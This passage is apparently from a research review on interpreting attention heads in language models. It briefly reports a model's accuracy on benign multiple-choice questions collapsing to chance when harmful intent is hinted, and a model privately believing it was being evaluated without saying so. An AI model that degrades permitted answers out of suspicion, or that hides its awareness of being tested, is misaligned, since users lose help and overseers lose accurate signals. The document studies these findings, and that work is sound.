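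- Train SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and connect only features in adjacent layers.

With the first two, reconstruction errors accumulated in the residual stream across layers until error nodes dominated the attributions. Kamath and colleagues therefore chose residual-stream SAEs, although these make it harder to trace attributions through the MLPs. A transcoder feature replaces part of the MLP's nonlinear computation, but with SAE features, attributions have to pass through the MLP itself, using gradients at the activations on that prompt.

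Suppose an MLP unit outputs the amount by which the sum of two inputs exceeds 3, or zero if it doesn't. When both inputs are 2, the output is 1, and multiplying each input by its gradient gives each an attribution of 2. If one input falls to 0.5, the output is zero and the other input's attribution drops to zero, though its value is still 2. Edges through MLPs may therefore describe one prompt accurately but not a slightly different one.

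### Head loadings

An edge between SAE features in adjacent layers is the sum of a part that passes through attention, a part that passes through the MLP and a part that stays in the residual stream. For a source feature $s$ at position $j$ and a target feature $t$ at position $i$, the attention part is

$$\sum_h A^{(h)}_{ij}\, f_{j,s}\, f_{i,t}\; u_t^\top W_{OV}^{(h)} u_s .$$

Each term in this sum is one head's loading on the edge. It equals the head's OV attribution multiplied by the target's activation.

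Suppose another head in the same layer of the toy model attends to "Sally" with a weight of 0.5 and has a gain of 0.2 from "current token is Sally" to "say Sally". Its OV attribution is 0.5 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.2, compared with 1.52 for the original head. The target's activation multiplies both numbers equally, so the original head contributes 88% of the attention part of the edge. A researcher would then use QK attribution to find out why that head attended to "Sally".

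### Finding an opposite

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est "* (the opposite of "small" is) with "grand". The earlier graph had edges from features for "small" to features for "large", and Ameisen's team had guessed that heads specialised in opposites produced them. Head loadings showed that a limited set of heads carried these edges. These heads' attention scores depended on "opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side, among other features.

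When Kamath and colleagues inhibited the "opposite" features on the query side, the model became much less likely to predict "grand" and began to predict words such as "peu" and "faible", which it treats as synonyms of "petit". Inhibiting the "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but weaker effect. So the model still represented smallness but no longer inverted it. We would expect this if the query determines when these heads are active and their $W_{OV}$ performs the inversion.

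*Antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models*, a 2024 post on open models, offers some evidence for the inversion itself, which the intervention doesn't test. The post examined a head in Pythia-1B whose largest $W_{OV}$ eigenvalues have negative real parts and almost no imaginary part. Such a matrix reverses the corresponding directions, and the post suggests that this turns a word into its opposite. Elhage and colleagues also found negative eigenvalues in heads that appear to erase information, so these eigenvalues aren't specific to antonyms.

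### Choosing an answer

For the question about World War II, Kamath and colleagues found a fairly small set of heads that carry information about "B" to the final position. A "correct answer" feature is active in these heads' keys at the correct option. It raises the attention score by interacting with a query feature that Luger and colleagues describe as "about to say an answer to a multiple choice question". It also interacts with the query-side bias, so these heads have some tendency to attend to correct answers in any context.

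To test this, Kamath and colleagues steered the "correct answer" features on the key side. They reduced these features over option B's tokens, and in two further experiments also added them over the tokens of option A or C. The model's answer changed in line with the proposed mechanism. The mechanism explains how the model picks out an option already marked as correct, but not how it recognises 1945 as correct. The graph suggests that features for 1945 as the end of the war combine with features for "end of World War 2" in the question. Error nodes obscure the inputs from other tokens, so Kamath and colleagues couldn't trace this step further.

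Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) provide independent evidence that models mark correct options. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, they trained linear classifiers on the residual stream at the line break after each option and found that it often contains a strong signal about whether that option is correct. A classifier can show that this information is present but not that the model uses it, which is why the steering result is important.

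"Correct answer" features can't be the whole explanation. As *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* points out, a model can't mark the correct option as it reads the options if the question comes after them, because the causal mask prevents the question from affecting earlier positions. Yet Llama 3.1 70B Instruct still scored 91.8% on a set of science questions with the options first, compared with 98.6% with the question first. For three combinations of Llama model and question type, the post listed the heads that together account for 80% of the direct effect on the correct answer in each format. The lists for the two formats were nearly identical, and the most important heads appeared in the same order.

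The result shows that these heads can select an answer without a "correct answer" feature at the option, but not that they ignore such features when available. A head can receive different signals in different prompts, as the mover head in GPT-2 Small does depending on which name comes first. When the options come first, the query might instead carry information from the question and match it against each option's content. QK attribution on both formats could distinguish these cases, but a list of heads isn't enough. The post also covers only Llama 3 models, so Claude 3.5 Haiku might behave differently.

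### Checking a statement

Kamath and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether the colour of a banana is yellow, with a yes or no answer. The model outputs "Yes", or "No" if "red" replaces "yellow". The researchers expected it to compute a banana's colour first and then compare that with the stated colour, but they found no clear evidence of a separate first step.

Tracing back from "Yes" led to a feature for plausible properties of things, and tracing back from "No" led to a feature for discordant statements. Both features received strong inputs from the "banana" token, including from fairly generic features of nouns. The inputs differed somewhat between the prompts, but nothing about them suggested why one set would indicate a true statement and the other a false one.

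Different heads attend from the colour to "banana" depending on whether the two fit. What Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads attend when they fit, and discordance heads attend when they don't. The table shows how each pair of features affects the scores, with the colour on the query side and "banana" on the key side.

| Feature pair | Concordance heads | Discordance heads |
|---|---|---|
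| yellow with banana | raises the score | lowers the score |
| red with banana | lowers the score | raises the score |

When a concordance head attends to "banana", its $W_{OV}$ turns features there into "plausible property" features at the colour token, while a discordance head's $W_{OV}$ turns them into "discordant statement" features. What the attention layer writes therefore depends on which heads attend, and an attribution graph without head loadings would not show the comparison.

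In the prompt with "yellow", Kamath and colleagues then reduced one "yellow" feature and added one "red" feature in the query-side input to these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No" even with moderate steering. Scaling the output of a single head of either kind could also flip the answer, and scaling several heads together strengthened the effect.

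It took stronger steering to turn "No" into "Yes" through concordance heads than to turn "Yes" into "No" through discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may check different aspects of a statement, all of which must fit, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it. Similarly, a person can reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 without doing the multiplication.

The experiment is strong evidence that these heads compare the colour with the banana, but weaker evidence that the model never computes the banana's colour. An earlier layer could add "yellow" to the vector at "banana", and an SAE could include that part in a feature that researchers label "banana". The heads would then match yellow with yellow, but QK attribution would still list a match between "yellow" and "banana".

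The same heads appear to check arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" if 6 replaces 5. From the "23" token, the concordance heads attend more to the second number when the sum is right, and the discordance heads do so when the sum is wrong. A query-side feature for numbers 5 apart interacts with "5" or "6" on the key side. The interaction with "5" is positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads, and both signs reverse for "6". The model seems to check whether the second number matches the interval between 18 and 23, rather than adding 18 and 5. The evidence here consists of attention patterns and attributions, with no steering experiment like the one for bananas.

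A further check needs no features at all. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ skew positive for the concordance heads and negative for the discordance heads. Their sum equals the sum of the diagonal entries, which gives

$$\sum_k \lambda_k = d \cdot \operatorname{average}\left(u^\top W_{QK}\, u\right),$$

where $d$ is the dimension of the residual stream and the average is over random directions $u$ of length one. If the sum is positive, a direction present at both positions raises the score on average, and if it is negative, such a direction lowers it. This fits heads that look for matches and mismatches, provided that things which belong together, such as "yellow" and "banana", have parts of their vectors in common. As with the test for copying heads, the average can hide exceptions, so the signs don't prove that a head treats any particular pair this way.

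### What steering establishes

Steering only the query or key inputs of chosen heads is a fairly precise test, because any change in the answer must have started with those heads' attention. But adding a feature shows only that the heads can produce an answer this way, and a large enough addition may activate a mechanism that the model barely uses normally. Removing a feature is better evidence that the model relies on it, though later heads may compensate. Reducing a feature below zero, or scaling up a head's output, can also create activations that don't occur in ordinary text.

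Ameisen and colleagues tested their original graphs more broadly and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating the first feature in the model. They also made the same changes in the model with frozen attention and in the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so a single edge is more trustworthy than a long chain. These figures come from transcoder graphs, so they don't validate the graphs built from residual-stream SAEs.

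Error nodes represent what the features fail to capture, and they can end a trace because they have no incoming edges. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware whose wording was disguised with scrambled letters and capitalization. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what led to the refusal.

### Inhibition

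Attribution graphs also tend to miss inhibitory causes because, by default, they include only active features, and an answer may depend on a feature that stayed inactive. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that it suppresses for familiar names. Ameisen and colleagues had to compare a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" to find these features.

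Head loadings have the same weakness because the attention weight is one of their factors. With "yellow" in the prompt, the discordance heads attend little to "banana", so their loadings are small. The heads' role becomes clear only after comparing this prompt with the one containing "red". Features that lower a competing token's score are also easy to miss.

A later Anthropic study, in the November 2025 issue of *Circuits Updates*, did find inhibition, using many prompts and QK attribution. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 multiple-choice questions, each with two options. When researchers added a statement suggesting that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. The "correct answer" feature was still more active over the correct option in about 93% of cases, but the heads that normally select that option no longer reliably attended to it.

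The attributions pointed to a query feature for refusing a request and offering an alternative. This feature interacted negatively with key features for detecting harm. In a typical head with this pattern, the interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random feature pairs. The refusal feature did not interact significantly with "correct answer" features. Steering the refusal feature negatively raised accuracy to 93%, and steering it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same effect.

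The key side is less certain. Lowering both options' scores equally would leave the ratio of their attention weights unchanged, so the harm features would need to lower the correct option's score more. But reducing a harm feature there did not consistently restore the right answer, while adding it at the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. The researchers think the model may assess harm across many layers, and they found that error terms also interact with the refusal feature. They present all this as preliminary.

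### Later tools and criticism

Many researchers still use graphs with frozen attention. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) follows Ameisen and colleagues' procedure, so its graphs can trace what heads write but not why they attend where they do. An open-source alternative became available in April 2026, when the website Neuronpedia began generating graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include attention features as well as transcoder features (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, 2026). The graphs use a replacement for attention developed by the research group OpenMOSS. For each attention feature, the site lists the query and key features that contribute most to where it attends, individually and in pairs.

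*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measures both how well transcoders reconstruct each MLP's output and how well the whole model works when they replace its MLPs. Replacing the MLPs with transcoders changed the model's predictions substantially more than replacing them with any of the study's sparse versions of the MLPs' own neurons, even though the transcoders' reconstruction error was comparable. This weakens the case for treating a transcoder graph as a description of the original model. The graphs that Kamath and colleagues built from residual-stream SAEs don't depend on transcoders, but they also don't define a replacement model that one could test this way.

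Each of these graphs describes one prompt. Kamath and colleagues name each head after what it does on the prompt under study and don't expect that to be its only role. The concordance heads reappear in arithmetic, which suggests that they have a broader function, but a few prompts about colours and sums can't show what else they do or which kinds of mismatch they miss.

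## Whether one attention head does one thing

Researchers usually name a head after the first task on which they notice it. Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, their tool for inspecting heads, to show what heads do across a much wider range of text. They found that a head's behaviour there "rarely matches what a narrow task suggests". A head can resist a simple description for three different reasons:

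- It may be polysemantic, meaning that it carries out several unrelated behaviours.
- It may contribute to behaviours that are spread over several heads and that no single head shows clearly. When a layer has more such behaviours than heads, they are in attention superposition.
- It may do one thing that takes many dimensions to describe.

Splitting a polysemantic head into parts should make it easier to understand, but splitting a single high-dimensional behaviour would separate parts that belong together. A behaviour spread over several heads has to be pieced together from those heads.

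### Heads compared with neurons

An MLP neuron writes one fixed direction, scaled by its single activation. If it responds to both cats and cars, it writes the same direction for both, so later layers need other neurons to distinguish them. Luger and colleagues describe this as superposition by definition.

A head has more room. Suppose that part of its output-value matrix is

$$W_{OV} = a_1 b_1^\top + a_2 b_2^\top ,$$

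where $b_1$ is a feature of years, $b_2$ is a feature of long words, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are perpendicular. Attending to a year writes $a_1$ and attending to part of a long word writes $a_2$, so a later layer can tell them apart from this head alone. $W_{QK}$ also has enough dimensions for separate matches. A head can therefore be polysemantic without any superposition.

The claim about neurons depends on how one defines superposition, though the argument about heads holds either way. Shi and colleagues require that the features' directions overlap, and they point out that a rotation can make neurons polysemantic without overlap. For example, if "cat" has the direction $(1, 1)$ across two neurons and "car" has $(1, -1)$, the first neuron responds to both features although their directions are perpendicular. A later layer needs the second neuron to tell them apart, but by this definition there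 is no superposition.

### A head with three jobs

The clearest polysemantic head in the HeadVis study is in an early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Earlier work had found that it measures line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that, on ordinary text, it also connects the pieces of split years and split words. The tokenizer splits "1776" into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". In "interpretability", it attends from "ability" to "interpret". Few of the examples they looked at fell outside these three behaviours.

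A head can represent different tokens similarly, so its three apparent behaviours might be one. To check, the researchers took the token pairs for which the head's output vectors were longest and collected the queries, keys and outputs. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three sets, years, words and line breaks formed separate clusters.

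Luger and colleagues treat PCA as a source of hypotheses, because the directions with the most variation may have no effect on the attention score. The outputs cluster as one would expect if later layers can tell the behaviours apart, but the clusters don't show whether other heads contribute to the same behaviours. The researchers have not determined whether superposition is involved. As a stronger test, they suggest finding three heads that each perform one behaviour and together reproduce the original head. Nobody has yet done this for the line-width head.

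Even in this favourable case, the feature-level explanation was incomplete. For individual years, QK attribution paired a feature for the three-digit ending with a feature for "1", which suggested a rule covering every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, and they give no reason for the cutoff. The attribution for 1776 may be entirely correct, but the cutoff can't be predicted from it.

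### A head with one broad job

The head that helps Claude 3.5 Haiku answer multiple-choice questions is much harder to classify. None of the examples that activate it most strongly are multiple-choice questions, and PCA of its queries, keys and outputs shows one continuous cloud. Its output side copies whatever the attended token holds, while its query and key features vary with the task.

Those features don't mix across tasks. For instance, the query feature for answering a multiple-choice question is never active together with the key feature for sentiment. One could therefore say that the head has a separate behaviour for each task, or that it always does the same thing, which is to find content marked as relevant when the model is about to repeat it.

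Luger and colleagues lean towards the second description, mainly because $W_K$ maps the "correct answer" feature close to other features that mark relevant content. When they applied the same analysis to a year feature in the line-width head, the closest features were all about years. This comparison is informative because it depends on how the head treats the features rather than on whether a person can think of a label that covers them all. However, the ranking of the closest features could change with the choice of coordinates, as with any cosines inside a head.

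The bigger difficulty is that "relevant content" is too vague to test. With a precise description, researchers could check every example and count the failures, as they did in the study of the suppression head in GPT-2 Small. Luger and colleagues have only a loose template that fits the few examples they examined, and they say they aren't fully convinced that the head does one thing. It is even less clear whether the mid-layer head with same-set suppression does one thing.

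### One behaviour in several dimensions

If the answer-selection head has a single behaviour, describing it may take many dimensions. Luger and colleagues suspect that sums of one-dimensional heads can't approximate every real head. The toy head shows why. Its scores of 3, 1 and 0 come from adding the scores of two matches, which are 2, 0 and 0 for one and 1, 1 and 0 for the other. Two one-dimensional heads, each making one of these matches, would have the following attention patterns.

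| Head | Sally | Tom | visiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-Aunt match only | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Name match only | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Both matches in one head | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The third row is not a weighted sum of the first two. Adding scores before the softmax multiplies their exponentials, so the original head gives more weight to tokens that satisfy both conditions in a way that two separate heads can't reproduce.

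Luger and colleagues think that most attention behaviours might need only two to six dimensions, which researchers could probably interpret, but that some might need nearly all of a head's dimensions. The best-understood example needs only a few dimensions.

### Counting characters on a curve

Much of the text that language models learn from has line breaks at a fixed width. Predicting the next break requires the number of characters already on the line, the line width and the length of the next word. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku makes this prediction. In one prompt, lines have at most 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word should be "aluminum". With a space and a full stop, that word needs ten more characters, so the model predicts a line break. If the next word should be "tin" instead, it fits,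 and the model writes it.

The researchers averaged the residual stream vectors after the second layer for each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a curve that twists through several dimensions, six of which capture 95% of the variation. Ten learned features cover the curve in overlapping stretches. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. A straight line would store the count poorly, because keeping 150 values far enough apart would require some very long vectors, and normalisation would remove most of the differences in length.

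Tests showed that the model uses the point's position on this curve to predict line breaks. Deleting the six-dimensional subspace greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. In the "aluminum" prompt, the researchers replaced the part of the vectors in this subspace with the average for a different count, which changed whether the model broke the line.

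### Detecting the end of the line

A second curve, stored at the line breaks, represents the width of the preceding line. Some heads compare the two curves by attending from the current token to a line break when the current line is nearly full.

A simplified version uses circles. Let the count $i$ have the vector $\phi(i) = (\cos \omega i, \sin \omega i)$, let the width $k$ have the vector $\phi(k)$, and let $W_{QK}$ rotate the width vector back by $\varepsilon$ characters. With the scaling absorbed, the attention score is

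$$s = \phi(i)^\top \phi(k - \varepsilon) = \cos\big(\omega\,(k - i - \varepsilon)\big),$$

which peaks when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain. If $\varepsilon = 5$, the peak comes at a count of 45 for 50-character lines and 75 for 80-character lines, so one matrix works for every width. A head that represented both numbers along a single line could only multiply them. Its score would keep rising with the count and would have no peak near the end of the line.

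Extra dimensions make the peak sharper. Suppose the circle turns by 1.8 degrees per character, and a second one turns five times as fast.

| Characters from the peak | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the slow circle | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Score from both circles | 2.00 | 0.95 | −0.19 | 1.31 |

The score now falls quickly but rises again farther out. Gurnee and colleagues see the same rebound in the real model and call it ringing. They show that it arises whenever a curve with many distinguishable points has to fit into few dimensions. They think the softmax keeps it from doing much harm.

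To see what real heads do, the researchers trained linear classifiers for each count and each width, then compared the classifiers' directions. In the residual stream, each count is most similar to the equal width, but the cosine is only about 0.25. After one head's $W_Q$ is applied to the count directions and its $W_K$ to the width directions, each count aligns best with a slightly larger width, with a cosine close to 1. A randomly chosen head in the same layer shows almost none of this structure. The cosine near 1 depends partly on the first head's coordinates, but on actual text that head's attention to the line break peaks shortly before the end of the line, as expected from the geometry.

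The model has several such heads, each with a different offset. One of them gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left, so it can't distinguish these cases on its own. Each head's output varies along roughly a single direction. The sum of three heads' outputs traces an evenly spaced curve in two dimensions, which distinguishes all the distances that matter. Changing the position on this second curve also changed the model's prediction of a line break.

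Late in the model, the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word are represented in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gurnee and colleagues believe the model must do something more complicated for words of several tokens.

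### Where the count comes from

Several heads in the first layer together compute the number of characters since the last line break. For a certain number of tokens after the break, each head attends only to the break, then spreads its attention over more recent tokens. The head's $W_{OV}$ turns this split of attention into a rough estimate of the count, assuming about four characters per token, and corrects it for longer or shorter tokens. The heads cover different ranges, and their outputs, each nearly a straight line, add up to a curve. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers raise this to 0.97.

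Knowing the mechanism helped the researchers find a way to disrupt it. They found that, in other kinds of text, some of the counting heads attend to "@@" instead of the previous line break. This makes sense in listings of code changes, where "@@" can mark the place from which to count. When they inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it there too, and the model no longer favoured a line break. Most of 180 other two-character strings had only a moderate effect. The few that disrupted the prediction as strongly were mostly associated with code, and the effect was larger for strings that the heads attended to more.

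Sinii (2026), in *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold*, found the counting curve in Llama 3.1 8B as well. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports SAE features in open models that respond to particular ranges of positions. The automatically generated labels for these features often did not describe their role in counting.

### Features or geometry

QK attribution provided the first clue to this mechanism. For a head that detects the end of the line, the top query feature represented a count of 35 to 50 characters, and the top key feature represented a previous line width of 40 to 60. This pair correctly describes one attention score, but if the count and the line width have ten features each, describing the head's behaviour takes a table of 100 pair weights. The geometric account replaces the table with a rotation and an offset. Gurnee and colleagues call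 the unnecessary detail a "complexity tax".

They still needed the features, however. Their first attempts used classifiers and interventions without features and made little progress, because they were looking for the wrong quantities in the wrong places. The curve was also fairly easy to find once they knew that the variable was a number. It is unclear what shape, if any, would correspond to "content marked as relevant".

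### Behaviours spread over several heads

The line-break heads work together, but Luger and colleagues don't count them as attention superposition because each head is interpretable by itself. In an invented example that would count, a model has to complete "keep … in mind", "keep … at bay" and "keep … under wraps" with two heads that both attend to "keep". Head 1 adds at most 10 to the logit of "mind" and at most 7 to that of "bay". Head 2 adds at most 7 to the logit of "bay" and at most 10 to that of "wraps".

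| Current token | Weight of head 1 | Weight of head 2 | "mind" | "bay" | "wraps" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | 1 | 0 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| at | 0.7 | 0.7 | 7 | 9.8 | 7 |
| under | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 10 |

The correct word always scores highest, so the two heads together carry out three behaviours. Neither head favours "bay" by itself, and without head 2 the model would complete "keep … at" with "mind". Someone who studied the heads one at a time would miss the second behaviour, which is completing "keep … at" with "bay".

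Anthropic's first toy model of attention superposition used patterns of this kind. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* explains that having more completions than heads was expected to force the heads to share, since one head can't tailor what it writes to the current token. The task didn't require sharing, because one head that copies and another that does the reverse can solve it exactly.

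A later toy model from Anthropic has fewer heads than the five "true" heads whose output it is trained to reproduce. The true heads have sparse attention patterns and sparse output-value matrices. The trained heads share the five behaviours in geometric arrangements much like those of features in ordinary superposition. However, the model forms its attention patterns by mixing the five true ones, so it doesn't show that queries and keys could produce such mixtures.

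Evidence from language models is indirect. In *Progress on Attention* (April 2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained replacements for an attention layer in an 18-layer model. When each learned feature could use only one head's attention pattern, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. These features also attended between seemingly unrelated tokens more often. In a separate test, one SAE trained on the values of two layers needed about half as many active features as two SAEs trained on one layer each. The team concluded that attention superposition probably occurs within and across layers.

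These results are good evidence that several heads contribute to the same behaviours, but that is not quite the same as superposition. A single-head feature would also be at a disadvantage if heads duplicated one another, or if a behaviour needed one head's pattern minus another's. Jermyn and colleagues often saw features that attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, which fits the second case. Neither case requires the layer to have more behaviours than heads.

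As of May 2026, Luger and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Jermyn's, still suspected that attention superposition exists but wrote that they had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They would accept as an example a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but becomes clear when one looks at a few heads together. Another possibility is a behaviour hidden in the weak activations of many heads, each of which seems to do something else when strongly active.

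In the closest later result, from October 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues split the attention weights of a four-layer model into pieces that usually span several heads. They traced three behaviours through such pieces, including attending to the previous token and distinguishing uses of "there" that assert existence from similar constructions. This shows that single heads are often the wrong unit in that model. It doesn't establish that the model has more attention behaviours than heads, and larger models may differ from one this small. In Qwen3-4B, roughly ninety heads match sentence classes, which shows that a larger model can also spread a behaviour across many heads. Gao and Gao attribute this to the limited effect of each head rather than to a shortage of heads.

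### How complete an explanation to expect

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding a model by breaking it into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to catch problems by reading their output. Another is that the team needs to investigate incidents such as cyberattacks by AI models on real systems.

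Lindsey also reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, whereas translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Used on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Such a description can be very useful without identifying any head that contributed to the belief.

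Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. These decisions partly reflect how urgent the teams consider other work, so they don't prove that complete explanations are impossible. But results on very small models suggest that such explanations are far off. According to *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026), the largest model that researchers at the Alignment Research Center more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They tried hard to understand one with 432 parameters and failed. The query matrix of a single head in Bushnaq and colleagues' small language model has 98,304.

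Cammarata is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition in an image model because architectural problems and weak tools made neurons in the later layers look incoherent. Cammarata reports that with ordinary improvements to the architecture, at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret, and that most neurons in much larger models are now understandable. If this is right, MLP layers may need less untangling than many researchers assume. But the argument is about neurons, and a neuron is much simpler than an attention head because it has a single output direction.

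## Replacing or retraining attention to separate its functions

A neuron is comparatively simple because it has a single output direction. Researchers have tried to give attention the same property in two ways. They either train a replacement for an attention layer, built from many small units whose combined output approximates the layer's, or train the model itself so that its attention is easier to interpret.

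### Thousands of one-direction heads

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, introduced low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. A Lorsa layer receives the same input as an attention layer and learns to predict that layer's output. Each of its units is a small attention head that reads one direction $w_V$ and writes one direction $w_O$. At position $i$, it adds

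$$z_i\, w_O, \qquad z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(w_V \cdot x_j).$$

Only the units with the largest $z_i$ write anything at a given token. Each group of units shares queries and keys, and therefore an attention pattern.

| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units | 6,144 | 32,768 |
| Separate attention patterns in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |
| Units active at each token | 64 | 128 |

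An ordinary head already resembles one of these groups. Its $W_{OV}$ is a sum of 64 or 128 rank-one pieces that share one attention pattern, but the choice of pieces depends on the arbitrary coordinates of the values. In Lorsa, the choice matters because the number of active units is limited, so training favours directions that let a few units produce most of the output at each token.

In one set of tests, a Lorsa layer left 11.3% of the variance in the attention output unexplained. When He and colleagues fixed the queries and keys to those of the original heads, the unexplained share rose to 12.4%. They conclude that Lorsa learns something about where to attend that the original query and key matrices don't contain. But the difference is small, so most of the reconstruction doesn't depend on new attention patterns. Lorsa's errors correlate in size and direction with those of SAEs trained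 on the same layer, which suggests that the two methods miss some of the same structure.

### What the units do

One unit in Pythia-160M performs induction only for the word "you". It attends to an earlier "you" if the token before that "you", such as "thank" or "with", matches the current token, and then promotes "you". Other units perform induction for last names or Italian text, predict the abbreviation of a preceding phrase, or predict the next number. The 2026 conference version of *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* adds "subtoken induction heads", which work at the character level.

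In Llama 3.1 8B, six units bring the two numbers in "36+62=" to the final position. Each reports one rough property of a number:

| Number | First unit | Second unit | Third unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | between 27 and 43 | ends in 4, 5 or 6 | ends in 6, 7 or 8 |
| 62 | between 38 and 63 | between 55 and 99 | ends in 2 |

Only 36 satisfies the first three conditions, and only 62 satisfies the other three. The descriptions apply to addition, but for multiplication, the unit for numbers ending in 2 responds when the second number is 2 or 12.

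To compare Lorsa with SAEs more systematically, He and colleagues had GPT-4o describe a sample of units and then predict their behaviour from the descriptions. Across 24 comparisons in Pythia-160M, Lorsa scored higher in six and lower in three, with no significant difference in the other fifteen. Both methods scored worse in deeper layers. Most Lorsa units and most attention SAE features were inactive.

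About half of the units in Pythia-160M get at least 90% of their output from a single original head. A quarter need two heads to reach that level, and the rest need three or more. He and colleagues interpret this spread across heads as attention superposition, but duplicated heads could produce the same result. The "you" unit, for instance, draws almost equally on two heads that both perform induction. Lorsa learns only from the layer's total output, so nothing in its training keeps such heads apart.

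### Mixing the model's own attention patterns

A multi-token transcoder keeps the original attention patterns and learns how to combine them. It first computes feature activations $f_{j,m}$ at every token, much as an SAE does. Each feature $m$ then has a learned weight $\lambda_{mh}$ for each head, and at position $i$ it writes its output direction $d_m$ with strength

$$\sum_h \lambda_{mh} \sum_{j \le i} A^{(h)}_{ij}\, f_{j,m}.$$

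The sum over $h$ can include an extra "head" that attends only to the current token. The weights can be negative, so a feature can measure a change between tokens. For example, with a weight of 1 on the current token and −1 on a previous-token head, activations of 0.5 on the previous token and 2 on the current token give an output of 1.5.

Jermyn and colleagues trained multi-token transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. An earlier attempt at a wide replacement layer with its own queries and keys had been difficult to train. One transcoder feature attends to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a list of 1s. Another tracks negative sentiment that is about to be negated, and its output changes sign at the negation. Induction features mostly use known induction heads, and several of these features often have nearly identical head weights.

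They also tested whether it helps to jointly learn what information moves and where it moves. For comparison, they alternated between training an ordinary SAE and training a second decoder that moved each SAE feature through a single head. Only the SAE's training shaped the features. The results were much harder to interpret, and features often attended broadly or had several meanings. This suggests that what moves and where it moves are linked in the original model. However, multi-token transcoders inherit the model's attention patterns, so they can't explain why a head attended to a token.

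### The problem with single directions

A behaviour such as copying needs more than one direction. Suppose a single Lorsa unit did the toy head's copying by reading both "current token is Sally" and "current token is Tom" and writing the sum of "say Sally" and "say Tom". Attending to "Sally" would promote both names equally. Lorsa therefore needs a separate unit for each name, or at least for each group of names that it doesn't distinguish. The original head copies whatever it attends to, but Lorsa spreads this behaviour across many units, so researchers have to piece it together again.

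Grouping features with similar head weights is one way to do this. When Jermyn and colleagues tried it, group sizes followed a smooth power law however many groups they asked for, although they had expected many small groups for narrow associations and a few large ones for copying. So there may be no natural number of output dimensions that a substitute's units should have. This is also why Lorsa doesn't yet provide the test that Luger and colleagues propose for a polysemantic head. That test requires one new head for each whole behaviour.

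Lorsa's units are still complex on the query-key side. He and colleagues kept as many query and key dimensions as the original heads have, because using fewer made the reconstruction much worse. Explaining why a unit attends to a token therefore still requires QK attribution, and because units share attention patterns, it is uncertain whether each can be understood independently. They suggest that some behaviours may need many query-key dimensions. Induction, for example, has to match many different previous tokens.

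Jermyn and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tried to reproduce attention patterns by adding up simple scores, each the product of one query feature and one key feature. They couldn't match the patterns well with far fewer active features than a head has dimensions. In nearly every version, about 1,000 induction features accounted for almost all of the fit, and adding more features didn't help. They suspect the design is at fault rather than the training. Two teams reached similar results by different methods, so many attention patterns probably don't reduce to a few one-dimensional matches.

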